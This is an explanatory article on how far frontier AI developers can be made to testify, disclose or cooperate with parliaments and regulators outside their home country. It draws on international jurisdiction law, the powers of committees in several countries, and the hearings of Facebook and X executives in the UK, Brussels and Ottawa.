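# What frontier AI developers owe to parliaments and regulators outside their home country

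## Why would an AI developer owe anything to a country it is not based in?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, and very few countries have one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. OpenAI released 19 of these models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Epoch AI picks the models on the underlying list by hand, so the count is not a census, but its *Geopolitics of AI* also puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else.

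Frontier AI developers have users in nearly every country, and some of those users come to harm. The legislature and courts of a developer's home country, where it is incorporated and headquartered, can fully compel it. Legislators in other countries had no part in writing the laws under which the product is made, but they represent people who use it.

A model reaches foreign users by one of four routes. In direct sale, the user signs up with the developer, either in an app or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. API access was the most common way to release a notable model in 2025, accounting for 45 of 95 by Stanford HAI's count. In cloud resale, a cloud-computing company such as Amazon or Microsoft offers the model to its own customers, and the developer may never deal with them. With open weights, the developer publishes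 the trained model's numerical parameters, so anyone can download and run it, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer may also set up a local subsidiary to sell the model. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, for instance, name an Irish company as the supplier for residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and a Delaware company for residents of the United Kingdom.

### Testimony, disclosure and cooperation

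Owing something to a foreign parliament or regulator can mean owing testimony, disclosure, or cooperation. Testimony means appearing before an official body to answer its questions, usually in person and in public. Disclosure means handing over information, such as internal documents or incident reports, or giving outsiders access to a model so they can examine it. Cooperation takes place over a longer period and includes replying to letters, correcting faults that a regulator points out, and letting inspectors run tests.

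It helps to distinguish these duties because a company can perform one and skip the others. An executive may answer a committee's questions for two hours without giving it any documents. The duties also carry different burdens, since testimony takes up an executive's time and risks embarrassment, while a disclosure of trade secrets or security details cannot be undone.

Any of these duties may come from binding law, the company's own promises, or a moral or political claim. Law is the obvious source, and the main difficulty with it is determining how far one country's law extends.

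One example of a promise is the memorandum of understanding that Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, signed with Australia on 1 April 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to share its findings on emerging model capabilities and risks, and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The memorandum itself (Australian Government, 2026) is vaguer. It refers to "technical exchanges and collaborations", contains no commitment to testify, and includes a clause stating that it "is not intended to have legal effect". If Anthropic stopped sharing its findings, Australian ministers could complain in public but could not enforce the memorandum in court.

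Some promises have legal force. Under OpenAI's European terms, the law of a consumer's own country governs the contract, and the consumer can go to local courts. For business customers, California law governs the contract and disputes go to the courts of San Francisco. But OpenAI owes these duties only to its customers, so a parliament that wants answers can't rely on them.

The moral or political claim is that a company should explain its conduct to the people it exposes to risk or earns money from, whether or not a law requires it to. A committee that writes to a chief executive on another continent is often relying on little more than this claim. The company can reply that it already answers to its home government and could not run a business while answering to every legislature in the world. Both positions have some merit, and neither depends on the law of jurisdiction.

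### Making rules and carrying them out

International lawyers distinguish between two powers that everyday talk of "having jurisdiction" runs together. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make rules for someone. Jurisdiction to enforce is, in the definition that the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) gives to US judges, a country's ability to compel compliance with its laws or to punish noncompliance. (There is also a power of courts to hear a case, jurisdiction to adjudicate.)

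The classic statement of the difference comes from a September 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court.

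France argued that a state could prosecute a foreigner for what happened on a foreign ship only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that a state could do so unless a rule forbade it. The Court found for Turkey. It held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it. Within its own territory, though, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and courts to things that happened abroad, limited only by specific prohibitions. The judges looked through treaties, legal writers and earlier cases for a prohibition covering collisions at sea and found none.

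Turkey was able to try Demons because he had walked off the Lotus in a Turkish port. If the ship had sailed home instead, Turkey would have had the same right to prosecute him, but he would not have been in its custody.

In an aside, the judges wrote that if a warship near such a collision sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to investigate or take evidence, that would "undoubtedly be contrary to international law". So collecting evidence is an exercise of power, just as making an arrest is. On this reasoning, a European inspector has no right to enter an office in San Francisco and demand files unless the United States agrees. A letter is harder to classify. A polite request is hardly an exercise of power, but a demand backed by a fine seems to fall somewhere between that and an inspection.

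States can consent in advance to help with each other's investigations. The United States has done so through mutual legal assistance treaties with several countries, as the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) explains. But those treaties serve law enforcement, which doesn't include a parliamentary committee asking a chief executive to explain a product.

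The Lotus decision was also close, with the votes equally divided and the President's casting vote settling it. Judge Loder, dissenting, rejected the idea that a state may do anything that treaty or custom does not forbid, and argued that its criminal law cannot extend to what a foreigner does on foreign soil. The vote probably overstates the disagreement, since Judge Moore, another of the six dissenters, differed from the majority only over one article of the Turkish penal code.

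### What ties a foreign company to a state

Lawyers today usually hold that a state needs more than the absence of a prohibition to regulate something. The Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, an influential summary of the field by the American Law Institute, requires "a genuine connection" between a state and whatever it wants to regulate. Evan Criddle's *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024), which argues against this conventional view, lists the accepted connections, including conduct on the state's territory, substantial effects there, and the nationality of the person or company. Four connections matter most for an AI developer.

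**Conduct on the territory** is the least controversial basis for a state's authority over a foreign developer. Section 408 of the Restatement (reproduced on the online casebook site H2O) recognises a state's power to make law for persons, property and conduct within its borders. A US developer that runs a data centre in Sweden must follow Swedish law in running it.

A country may have authority over a foreign developer because of effects felt there. Section 409 covers conduct elsewhere that has "a substantial effect" within the territory. The Lotus judges reasoned similarly when negligence on a French ship had effects on a Turkish one, which they treated like Turkish territory. A modern equivalent might be a model on servers in Virginia that helps a fraudster empty bank accounts in Toronto. The word "substantial" is the weak point, because a model with users in every country has some effect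 in each, and a loose reading would give every state authority over its developer.

**Sale into the market.** This is better understood as a mixture of the previous two connections, because the sale and its results both happen locally. The Restatement does not list it separately, but legislators have built whole laws around it. The EU's data protection regulation applies in some circumstances to companies with no establishment in the EU if they process the data of people who are there, and the EU AI Act also covers developers outside the EU. This link is appealing because a developer that dislikes the rules can stay out of the market. That argument is somewhat weaker for open weights, because a developer that gives its model away has no sales to withdraw.

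A developer may owe something to a country because it has an establishment there. A subsidiary is a company under local law, and the state has full power over it. But it is a separate legal person from its parent, so an order to the subsidiary does not automatically bind the headquarters. A branch office, by contrast, is the foreign company itself, with staff and a lease in the country.

Criddle thinks these connections allow far too much. He argues that every people has a right to determine the laws that govern it within its own territory, and that a state violates this right when it imposes rules on foreigners abroad that their own people never endorsed. He regards this practice as a remnant of colonial government, and his examples include EU rules on how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI. Other scholars he cites argue that laws that apply abroad can promote international cooperation and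 protect goods that all countries share.

Criddle's principle seems to support both sides here. If Australians have the right to choose the laws that apply in Australia, that should include laws about which AI products companies may sell there. The objection has more force when a local rule determines how a developer trains a model, because the developer may train one model for the whole world. A safety test that the EU requires then changes the product in Ohio, whose voters had no say in it. How much this matters depends on the rule, since a duty to file a report in Europe doesn't affect anyone in Ohio.

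### Three letters to one developer

A hypothetical developer is a Delaware company that trains its models in the United States. It has a subsidiary in Dublin that sells to European customers and a branch office in Sydney with a dozen sales staff. It has no office in Canada, but Canadians subscribe directly through its app. After press reports that its model has given dangerous advice about medicines, the company receives three letters in the same week.

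The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, demands the company's safety test records. A Canadian parliamentary committee wants the chief executive to appear before it. An Australian senator, writing alone, asks the company to fix the fault and let Australian experts retest the model.

| Sender | Kind of duty | Ground for authority over the company | What the sender could physically reach |
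|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Disclosure | Sale into the EU market; subsidiary in Dublin | The Dublin company's staff, papers and money; the company's access to the EU market |
| Canadian committee | Testimony | Effects in Canada; sale to Canadians | Nothing, unless the chief executive travels to Canada |
| Australian senator | Cooperation | Sale to Australians; branch in Sydney | Nothing alone; a Senate committee could reach the Sydney staff and papers |

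The AI Office has both a sound basis for its demands and leverage over developers. The test records and the engineers who understand them are in the United States, but if a company withholds them, the office can make doing business in the European market expensive or impossible.

The Canadian state also has respectable legal grounds for regulating foreign developers, and its parliament could pass a law on the sale of AI models to Canadians. The committee is in a weaker position than the state. In February 2023, a clerk told Canadian members of parliament that a summons to someone outside the country has "little to no effect", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Committees can send invitations anywhere because an invitation needs no legal ground.

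The senator's case is the reverse. Under the Australian Senate's *General committee provisions*, the Senate gives a committee the power to summon witnesses and require documents, so one senator's letter is only a request. A committee could summon the developer's staff in Sydney if the senator persuaded it to, but they would probably know a good deal about sales and little about why the model gave bad advice. If the developer had signed a memorandum like Anthropic's, it would also have a promise to keep, but to the government rather than the senator.

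A developer partly decides which countries it answers to when it chooses where to open offices. Anthropic opened one in Sydney in April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users' data in early 2024, after a run of disputes that included a suspension of ChatGPT in Italy. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted the change as an effort to reduce friction with EU regulators. Since then, under a policy from OpenAI (2024), official requests about European users have gone to the Irish company under Irish law, while a US company serves most other users under US law. A developer with no foreign offices leaves foreign officials with little to seize, and some legislatures, including the EU's, have responded by requiring foreign companies to appoint a representative on their territory.

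## Can a foreign parliament force a company's executives to testify?

A foreign parliament generally can't force a company's executives to testify while they remain in their home country. They can decline a committee's invitation. A summons is a formal order to attend, and ignoring one can be contempt of parliament, the offence of obstructing a parliament's work. But parliaments' powers vary considerably, even over people within their jurisdiction.

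### United Kingdom

The House of Commons gives its select committees, the groups of MPs that examine government departments and public questions, the power to "send for persons, papers and records". According to Hannah White of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, this lets them compel evidence from anyone in the UK except the Crown and members of the two Houses. They rarely use this power. John Benger, then the most senior official of the House, told the Commons Committee of Privileges (*Oral evidence*, 2019) that committees had issued one summons between 1992 and 2007 and 11 or 12 since then, though they hear about 3,000 witnesses in a typical session.

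On paper the Commons can fine or imprison people who defy it. It last imposed a fine in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, according to Andrew Kennon's *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* (2018). Mark Hutton, another senior clerk, gave the committee several reasons why nobody has revived these powers. Judges doubted the power to fine as early as the eighteenth century. Imprisonment by order of MPs would probably conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. The police would probably not carry out a Speaker's warrant, because they work under statutes and no statute covers it. The barristers Hickman and Balfour-Lynn, in *Written evidence of Professor Tom Hickman QC and Harry Balfour-Lynn*, go further and argue that the powers over outsiders no longer exist in law.

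For a long time this mattered little because witnesses didn't know it. Evans recalls in *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons* that clerks discouraged committees from using their formal powers, for fear of destroying a "carefully cultivated illusion of omnipotence". Benger said a summons meant that if you don't turn up, "we will publish a criticism of you". Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum, destroyed the illusion when he declined an invitation from the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, ignored its summons, and then ignored an order from the whole House, the first of its kind in nearly a century. In April 2019 the House voted to admonish him, which is a formal reprimand. Less than four months later he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser, as Evans (2021) notes in *Will they come when you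 do call for them?*.

In May 2021 the Committee of Privileges, which deals with contempts, proposed a draft bill that would have made it a crime to ignore a select committee's summons without reasonable excuse, with the courts deciding guilt and punishment. The main objection was that this could conflict with Article IX of the Bill of Rights of 1689, which stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. A judge deciding whether a witness had a reasonable excuse might end up deciding whether the MPs should have called the witness at all. Evans thought critics overstated the danger, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have similar offences and their legislatures have not abused them.

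The committee revised the bill in June 2022. According to UK Parliament's *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation* (2022), the new version cut the maximum sentence from two years to six months and had the Speaker issue the summons. It also made clear that a witness who attended but answered poorly would commit no offence. The government replied that October. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts*, the inquiry closed on 30 May 2024 without a new law.

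The bill would have done little about foreign executives. When Irene Rosenfeld, the US-based chief executive of Kraft Foods, refused in 2011 to discuss Kraft's broken undertakings over its takeover of Cadbury, the committee could not have served an order on her outside the UK, according to Kennon. A new criminal offence would not have removed that obstacle. Sir Bernard Jenkin, a senior MP, told the Committee of Privileges that he could hardly see a remedy against US citizens, given how difficult it is to extradite anyone from the United States for a political purpose. The shorter sentence would have made extradition harder still, because the UK-US treaty covers only offences that carry at least a year in prison in both countries.

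The chair of a UK public inquiry already has the kind of power the committee wanted. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, the chair can order a person to give evidence, and anyone who refuses without reasonable excuse can be imprisoned for up to 51 weeks. Sir Wyn Williams had this power when he led the inquiry into the Post Office's wrongful prosecutions of its branch managers, but the Post Office's former chief lawyer, Jane MacLeod, lived in Australia and would not testify. Williams concluded that he had "no adequate means of compelling" her, according to Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*, and took her off the timetable. He already had a large number of documents about her role, which suggests that documents can sometimes make up for a missing witness.

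### Canada

Canada's House of Commons works on the same model but is more open about its geographical limits. The 2023 warning to members about summonses abroad matches the House's procedure manual, under which a committee "cannot summon a person who is in another country", as a clerk told members in 2020, according to openparliament.ca. (That was the third edition; the fourth is the House of Commons of Canada's *House of Commons Procedure and Practice* (2025).)

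Canadian parliamentary clerks have told members that a committee unable to enforce a summons abroad can try to enforce it if the person who ignored it later comes to Canada, according to openparliament.ca. An executive with family in Toronto or a conference in Montreal would have to consider that. One who never visits Canada can ignore the summons, as Mark Zuckerberg did when an earlier Canadian committee called him.

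The committee cannot punish anyone, so it reports the refusal to the House, which decides whether the refusal was a contempt and what to do about it. In April 2024 the House used this procedure against Kristian Firth, a government contractor whose answers to a committee had not satisfied members. It called him to the bar, the rail at the entrance to the chamber, for a reprimand and further questions, as the debate on openparliament.ca shows. The House last jailed a witness in 1913.

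Distance is a small obstacle for willing witnesses. Under the witness guide of the House of Commons of Canada, people can testify by video, and the House will send an approved headset to an address in Canada or the United States. An organisation normally chooses its own representative, although the committee may ask for a particular person. So when a chief executive in California turns down a Canadian committee, concerns about legal exposure or publicity are more plausible reasons than the cost of travel.

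### Australia

Australia has set out its parliament's power to punish contempt in statute, while Britain still relies on tradition. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either House can punish contempt with up to six months in prison or a fine of up to A$5,000 for an individual and A$25,000 for a corporation. The fines would be negligible for a frontier developer, so the prison term is the main threat. Neither House often needs to use it. According to the Senate's manual, participation in inquiries is voluntary in practice and summonses are rare.

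According to the manual, a committee can summon someone without inviting them first, in case a reluctant witness declines the invitation and then cannot be reached. Secretaries have delivered summonses by hand or by fax to a business or a lawyer's office. The Senate could not justly punish someone for failing to appear unless it was certain that they had received the summons.

But an executive who receives a summons in San Francisco may not be bound by it. Vanessa OLoan (2023) examined a similar problem for committees of the New South Wales parliament, which rely on a 1901 state law. The state can constitutionally make laws that apply outside its borders, but OLoan thinks the 1901 Act is highly unlikely to cover witnesses there, because it has no explicit words to that effect and requires summonses to be served in person.

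Her argument is about one state's statute, and the federal Act is worded differently. Still, it suggests that any parliament that wants to summon people abroad needs a law that clearly gives it that power and a way to enforce it. The Australian Senate could perhaps get the law, but it could not send an officer to make an arrest in California, for the reasons the judges gave in the Lotus case.

Australia's penalties are in the middle of the range that Evans compares. New Zealand's maximum fine is NZ$1,000, while an Irish law of 2013 allows fines of up to €500,000 and five years in prison for the most serious offences by witnesses. Evans found no case in which any of these parliaments had used its statutory penalties. He thinks this may mean the penalties work as a deterrent, but admits it could equally mean they are redundant. The Irish penalties are relevant because OpenAI contracts with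 European consumers through a company in Dublin.

### The European Parliament

The European Parliament represents one of the largest markets for AI but has some of the weakest powers over witnesses. Its ordinary committees can only invite private individuals and companies to testify. It can also set up temporary committees of inquiry to investigate breaches of EU law. These can require national governments and EU institutions to send officials, but they too can only invite private individuals and companies. In 2012 the Parliament drafted a regulation that would have let committees of inquiry summon witnesses, but it stalled after national governments and the European Commission objected.

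The Parliament does control access to its buildings. Lobbyists whose employers are on the EU's register of interest groups can get long-term passes, which the Parliament's rules allow it to withdraw if the employer refuses to attend a hearing without sufficient justification. It first did this in September 2017, after Monsanto, the US maker of the weedkiller glyphosate, declined to attend a hearing about claims that it had tried to influence research on the chemical's safety.

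In February 2024, the European Parliament withdrew the passes of 14 Amazon lobbyists. Members of its employment committee had wanted to question the company about warehouse conditions, but Amazon had turned down hearings and put off their visits to its sites. Amazon said it was very disappointed and wanted to engage constructively with policymakers.

Unlike a summons, this sanction works the same wherever the company is based. The Parliament grants the passes, so it can take them away from an American company as easily as from a French one. But the punishment is mild, because a banned company's lobbyists can still meet members outside the building, or the company can work through a trade association. The sanction probably matters most to companies affected by a law under negotiation, which for the past few years has included every large AI developer.

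### India

India's Supreme Court had to decide how far a state-level committee could go in making a company's local executive testify. After riots in Delhi killed more than 50 people in February 2020, the city's Legislative Assembly set up a Committee on Peace and Harmony, which looked into complaints that Facebook had let hate speech spread. That September, the committee summoned Ajit Mohan, the head of Facebook India, and warned that failing to appear could count as a breach of the assembly's privileges. Mohan challenged the summons in the Supreme Court, arguing that he had a right to remain silent and that the assembly had no authority over the subject.

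In *Ajit Mohan v. Legislative Assembly of Delhi* (July 2021), India's Supreme Court dismissed Mohan's petition as premature, since the committee had not yet taken any action against him. It also held that the assembly can summon outsiders as well as its own members. But it said Mohan could decline questions about police and public order, because the national government is responsible for those subjects in Delhi, unlike in India's states. The committee had meanwhile replaced its summons to Mohan with one to Facebook India, which could choose its own representative. In November 2021 the company sent its public policy director.

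The judgment shows AI developers that a committee can compel testimony much more easily when the company has a senior person in the country. Nobody had to ask whether Indian law applied in California. The dispute was about which subjects the committee could inquire into, and the committee mostly won. The Australian Senate may also face a subject limit. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Senate's Power to Obtain Evidence*, it may be able to compel evidence only on matters on which the federal parliament can make laws, although this would seldom restrict it much.

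### The United States Congress

The home legislature of most frontier developers is the US Congress. Its committees can summon witnesses by subpoena, and refusing to comply is a federal crime that carries one to twelve months in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. But Congress depends on federal prosecutors to bring such cases, and they sometimes decline.

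Congress can also reach US citizens abroad, because they remain subject to US law. The leading case is *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an oil executive who had moved to France, ignored subpoenas to testify at a criminal trial in Washington, and the court fined him $60,000. The Supreme Court upheld the fines because, as a citizen, he still owed duties to the United States. A court issued those subpoenas under a statute written for courts, but the principle that citizens keep these duties abroad also supports subpoenas from Congress.

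Congress cannot compel a foreigner abroad to testify. A Senate committee can invite the head of DeepSeek in Hangzhou or of Mistral in Paris, but either may decline, just as the head of OpenAI may decline an invitation from a committee in Canberra. The committee then has to look for something it can act on within its own country. In April 2025, for example, a House committee on competition with China subpoenaed three state-owned Chinese telecoms companies about their operations in the United States.

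If American legislators think a US company should not answer to foreign parliaments, a Chinese developer could decline their questions on the same grounds.

### What a committee can get hold of

In all of these countries, a committee's power over a foreign company depends on who and what it can find locally, which may include a visiting executive. In November 2018 Ted Kramer, the head of a US software company called Six4Three, was in London on business when the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee ordered him to hand over documents from his company's lawsuit against Facebook. Kennon thinks it inconceivable that any official would have been allowed to threaten him with a fine or prison, and no official had the power to bring him to the House. Kramer handed over the documents anyway, perhaps because he did not know the committee had almost no way to enforce its order, or perhaps because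 he didn't mind the papers coming out.

Business interests can lead a foreign executive to testify even when the law can't force them to. Rupert Murdoch, the American media owner, obeyed a summons from a Commons committee in July 2011 about phone hacking at his British newspapers. Kennon attributes this to Murdoch's business interests in the UK. But Rosenfeld also ran a company with a large British business, and she did not attend. Murdoch was in the middle of a national scandal and she wasn't, so public pressure may have mattered more than commercial interests.

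Local staff are the easiest to summon, but they usually know little about the model itself, as with the sales staff in the hypothetical developer's Sydney office. The Canadian clerks who said they could not force foreign witnesses to appear also pointed out that one person on the list was Canadian and had to come.

Documents could be more useful than testimony, if they are in the country. A committee can order a local subsidiary to produce its own records, which might include customer complaints, contracts, and emails with headquarters. Getting the parent company's files this way is much harder, because the subsidiary may have no right to them. A company that expected trouble from a particular parliament could also keep sensitive records out of its office in that country, and a committee would have little chance of knowing.

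### Protection and lies

In the UK, Canada and Australia, parliamentary privilege, the legal immunity that protects what people say in parliament, extends to witnesses. In Australia, no one can use a witness's evidence against them in a later court case, and it is a crime to punish someone for testifying. In Canada, the protection ends if the witness repeats the statement outside the meeting, and in exceptional cases the House can waive it. British law is weaker on retaliation, and Evans points out that nobody has ever used the 1892 Act meant to protect witnesses.

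These immunities bind only the courts of the country that grants them. If an American executive tells a committee in Ottawa that the company knew about a fault in its model, a Canadian court will not admit that as evidence against the company. But a California court hearing an injured user's lawsuit has no obligation to follow the Canadian rule. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer written answers, even when the executive has nothing to hide.

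Westminster-style parliaments punish lying lightly. In the UK, lying to a committee is a contempt, and the punishment is admonition. In 2012 a Commons committee accused three News International witnesses of misleading it about phone hacking. The House admonished two of them, but only in October 2016. A witness who lies on oath also commits perjury, but committees rarely administer an oath and nobody has ever faced that charge. In Australia, parliamentary privilege prevents prosecutors from using a witness's testimony to a committee in court. The Senate's manual therefore calls a sworn declaration to a committee "an empty gesture", and the Senate itself has to punish the lie as a contempt.

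American law is much harsher. A witness who knowingly makes a false statement to a congressional investigation can face five years in prison, even if they are not under oath. Witnesses in Congress also lack the broad immunity that Westminster-style parliaments give, although they can refuse to incriminate themselves. A US executive who gives a misleading answer to Congress therefore risks prison, but giving the same answer to the Australian parliament by video carries very little risk unless they travel to Australia.

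| Parliament | Power over a person abroad | Heaviest sanction for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | None; it cannot serve an order outside the UK | Admonition; fines and prison survive only in theory |
| Canadian House of Commons | None until the person enters Canada | Reprimand at the bar of the House; prison, last used in 1913 |
| Australian Senate | None in practice | Six months in prison; fine of A$5,000, or A$25,000 for a corporation |
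| European Parliament | None; it can only invite private persons, wherever they are | Loss of lobbyists' access passes |
| Delhi Legislative Assembly | None in practice; it can summon local executives | Punishment for breach of privilege, which can include prison |
| US Congress | Can subpoena US citizens, but not foreigners | Twelve months in prison, if prosecutors bring a case |

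## What happened when foreign parliaments called social media companies?

Parliaments have tested their powers over foreign companies mainly on social media firms, and on Facebook (called Meta since 2021) more than any other. Like the leading AI developers, most of these firms have headquarters in the United States, users nearly everywhere, and a famous leader whom legislators usually want to question.

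### The UK disinformation inquiry

The House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee opened an inquiry into "fake news" in September 2017. Facebook became its main subject in March 2018, when the press reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about millions of Facebook users from the maker of a quiz app. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, invited Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, to explain.

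Zuckerberg sent Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, instead. MPs asked him 414 questions on 26 April 2018, by the numbering in the transcript from the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (2018). According to the BBC's *Facebook's Zuckerberg faces formal summons from MPs*, Collins complained that Schroepfer had failed to answer many detailed questions about the business, although Facebook had assured the committee that he could represent Zuckerberg's views.

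The committee followed up with 39 written questions. Facebook replied to all of them, but added that Zuckerberg had "no plans to meet with the committee or travel to the U.K." (CBS News, *Facebook tells Parliament Zuckerberg "has no plans" to appear*). The statement about travel probably mattered more, because Collins had threatened a formal summons the next time Zuckerberg came to Britain.

Schroepfer did tell the committee some of what it wanted to know. According to VICE News' *British lawmakers just tore into a Facebook exec over Cambridge Analytica scandal*, he said Facebook had found "billing and administration connections" between Cambridge Analytica and AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that advertised for the Brexit campaign, although both firms denied any link. He also said Facebook had not known when it hired Joseph Chancellor in 2015 that he had co-founded the company behind the quiz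 app. Ten months later, the committee was still complaining that Facebook had not explained why it hired him.

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's final report, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019), accuses Facebook of sending witnesses who "had not been properly briefed on crucial issues" and then writing letters that left questions open. The MPs had "no doubt that this strategy was deliberate". The pattern is well documented, but the MPs inferred the intention, since they cited no internal plan to send ignorant witnesses. A chief technology officer may not know much about advertising sales. On the other hand, Facebook chose whom to send, and Collins said it had taken three months and a global scandal to get a follow-up to questions the committee asked in Washington in February 2018.

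The report also criticised Zuckerberg for having "shown contempt" towards Parliament, but this was not a legal finding. The committee had only invited him, whereas it had summoned Dominic Cummings and reported him to the House for defying the summons.

### The European Parliament, 22 May 2018

Zuckerberg did go to Brussels, where he met the leaders of the European Parliament's political groups in a livestreamed meeting. Twelve members asked questions one after another for more than an hour. Zuckerberg then had about ten minutes to reply, according to Agence Europe's *Format of Mark Zuckerberg's hearing in Parliament under fire*. This let him choose which questions to answer, as DW's *Zuckerberg apologizes to EU Parliament over data scandal* (2018) pointed out. He grouped his replies by theme, apologised for the data leaks, and promised written answers to the rest. One member asked six yes-or-no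 questions and told Zuckerberg he had answered none of them, according to The Drum's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg’s European Parliament inquisition* (2018).

The same member accused Zuckerberg of having asked for this format. Collins, watching from London, said only that Facebook had agreed to it. The Greens had wanted a direct answer after each question, and Greens/EFA's *Mark Zuckerberg at the European Parliament* (2018) blamed the Parliament's president, Antonio Tajani, for giving Zuckerberg "an easy way out". Tajani said that the group leaders had chosen the format together, but The New York Times also reported him as saying that he had devised it himself, because the Parliament did not usually invite chief executives and was treating Zuckerberg as a private citizen.

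This does not prove that Facebook asked for the format, though the company had no reason to object to it. Tajani also noted that Zuckerberg "was not obliged to come", according to The Parliament Magazine's *Mixed response to Zuckerberg EU hearing*. A parliament that can only invite a witness has little leverage over the terms, and Zuckerberg might have declined to attend if the questioning had been stricter.

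### The International Grand Committee

Collins then tried to increase the pressure by recruiting other parliaments. On 31 October 2018 he and Bob Zimmer, who chaired the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee, invited Zuckerberg to appear before members of several legislatures sitting together in London. Facebook declined, and declined again on 12 November when five parliaments made the request. Its letter said that Zuckerberg was "not able to be in London" on the day. Collins, Zimmer and colleagues (2018), in *‘International grand committee’ hearing*, replied that this did not rule out giving evidence, and offered a video link. Zuckerberg did not accept, so travel was probably not the main obstacle.

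The International Grand Committee met on 27 November with 24 members from Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Ireland, Latvia, Singapore and the UK. They left an empty chair for Zuckerberg. Facebook sent Richard Allan, its vice-president of policy solutions. He came willingly, although as a member of the House of Lords he was exempt from the committee's powers.

In 2011 Facebook settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and promised to get users' consent before sharing their data with third parties. Members asked Allan whether Zuckerberg knew that app developers could still get data about users' friends after that. Allan admitted that Zuckerberg and "all of us" knew, but said Facebook believed its privacy controls met the terms of the settlement. Ashkan Soltani, who had worked on the FTC's investigation, then told the members that part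 of Allan's evidence was false. The members arguably learned more from this exchange than the European Parliament had learned from Zuckerberg.

### The Six4Three documents

The committee's best evidence about Facebook came from Facebook's own emails, which were among the documents that Ted Kramer, the head of Six4Three, handed over in London. Six4Three had sued Facebook in California after losing access to data about users' friends, and the court had sealed the documents. The MPs called their demand for the documents "unusual, but lawful". It may have been lawful in Britain, but it required Kramer to disregard a court order at home.

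On 5 December 2018, the committee published 250 pages from the documents. Many of the emails were about the terms on which Facebook let app developers use its users' data. Facebook had announced in 2014 that it would restrict access to data about friends, but it gave wider access to some companies on a "whitelist", including Netflix, Airbnb and Lyft. In a September 2013 email, a manager discussed telling developers that they had to spend $250,000 a year on Facebook's new mobile advertising to keep their access to data. When Twitter launched the video app Vine in January 2013, an executive proposed cutting off its access to Facebook friends that day, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it."

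Zuckerberg had refused for months to give evidence to the committee, but he responded on Facebook within four hours of the publication. He defended the 2014 changes as a way to shut out "sketchy apps" that abused people's data. Facebook said Six4Three had cherry-picked the documents to tell one side of the story, according to ITPro's *Published Facebook documents expose data sharing agreements, Android firmware exploits*.

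The complaint about missing context has some merit. In October 2012, for example, Zuckerberg raised the idea of charging developers around ten cents per user each year to read Facebook data. Six weeks later, he wrote that he favoured letting apps see, free of charge, which of a user's friends also used them, if the apps let users share content back to Facebook. The emails are better evidence of what managers discussed than of what Facebook finally did. Still, without a trial, the committee concluded that Facebook had "intentionally and knowingly violated both data privacy and anti-competition laws".

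Collins may also have read too much into the files. At the London hearing, he suggested that Facebook had concealed Russian access to billions of pieces of data. Techdirt's *UK Hosts Theatrical Facebook Hearings On 'Fake News'* (2018) called that claim false.

### Ottawa, May 2019

The International Grand Committee met again in Ottawa on 28 May 2019. This time, the Canadian ethics committee formally summoned Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer. They ignored the summonses, and Facebook sent two policy executives, Kevin Chan and Neil Potts.

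The committee had no power over Zuckerberg or Sandberg in California, so it voted for an open summons, which officials would serve if either of them entered Canada. Nobody knows whether this would have worked, because there is no public record of anyone serving it. The summons presumably lapsed, along with the committee's other business, when Parliament was dissolved for the election that autumn.

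### Musk and X in Britain

In November 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began an inquiry into the role of social media in that summer's riots in Britain. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, wanted to question Elon Musk, the owner of X (formerly Twitter). The committee sent only an invitation, so headlines such as Joe.My.God.'s *Musk Defies Summons By Britain’s House Of Commons* (2024) exaggerated the dispute. Musk had reportedly not replied officially when The Independent published *Senior Labour politician questions Elon Musk’s ‘reluctance’ to appear before MPs*.

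X cooperated to some extent. On 25 February 2025 it sent Wifredo Fernandez, a senior director for government affairs, to testify beside policy directors from Meta and TikTok, according to the transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). The witnesses struggled to give clear answers about how their companies moderated content, according to City AM's *MPs slam Tiktok, Meta and X over misinformation failures*.

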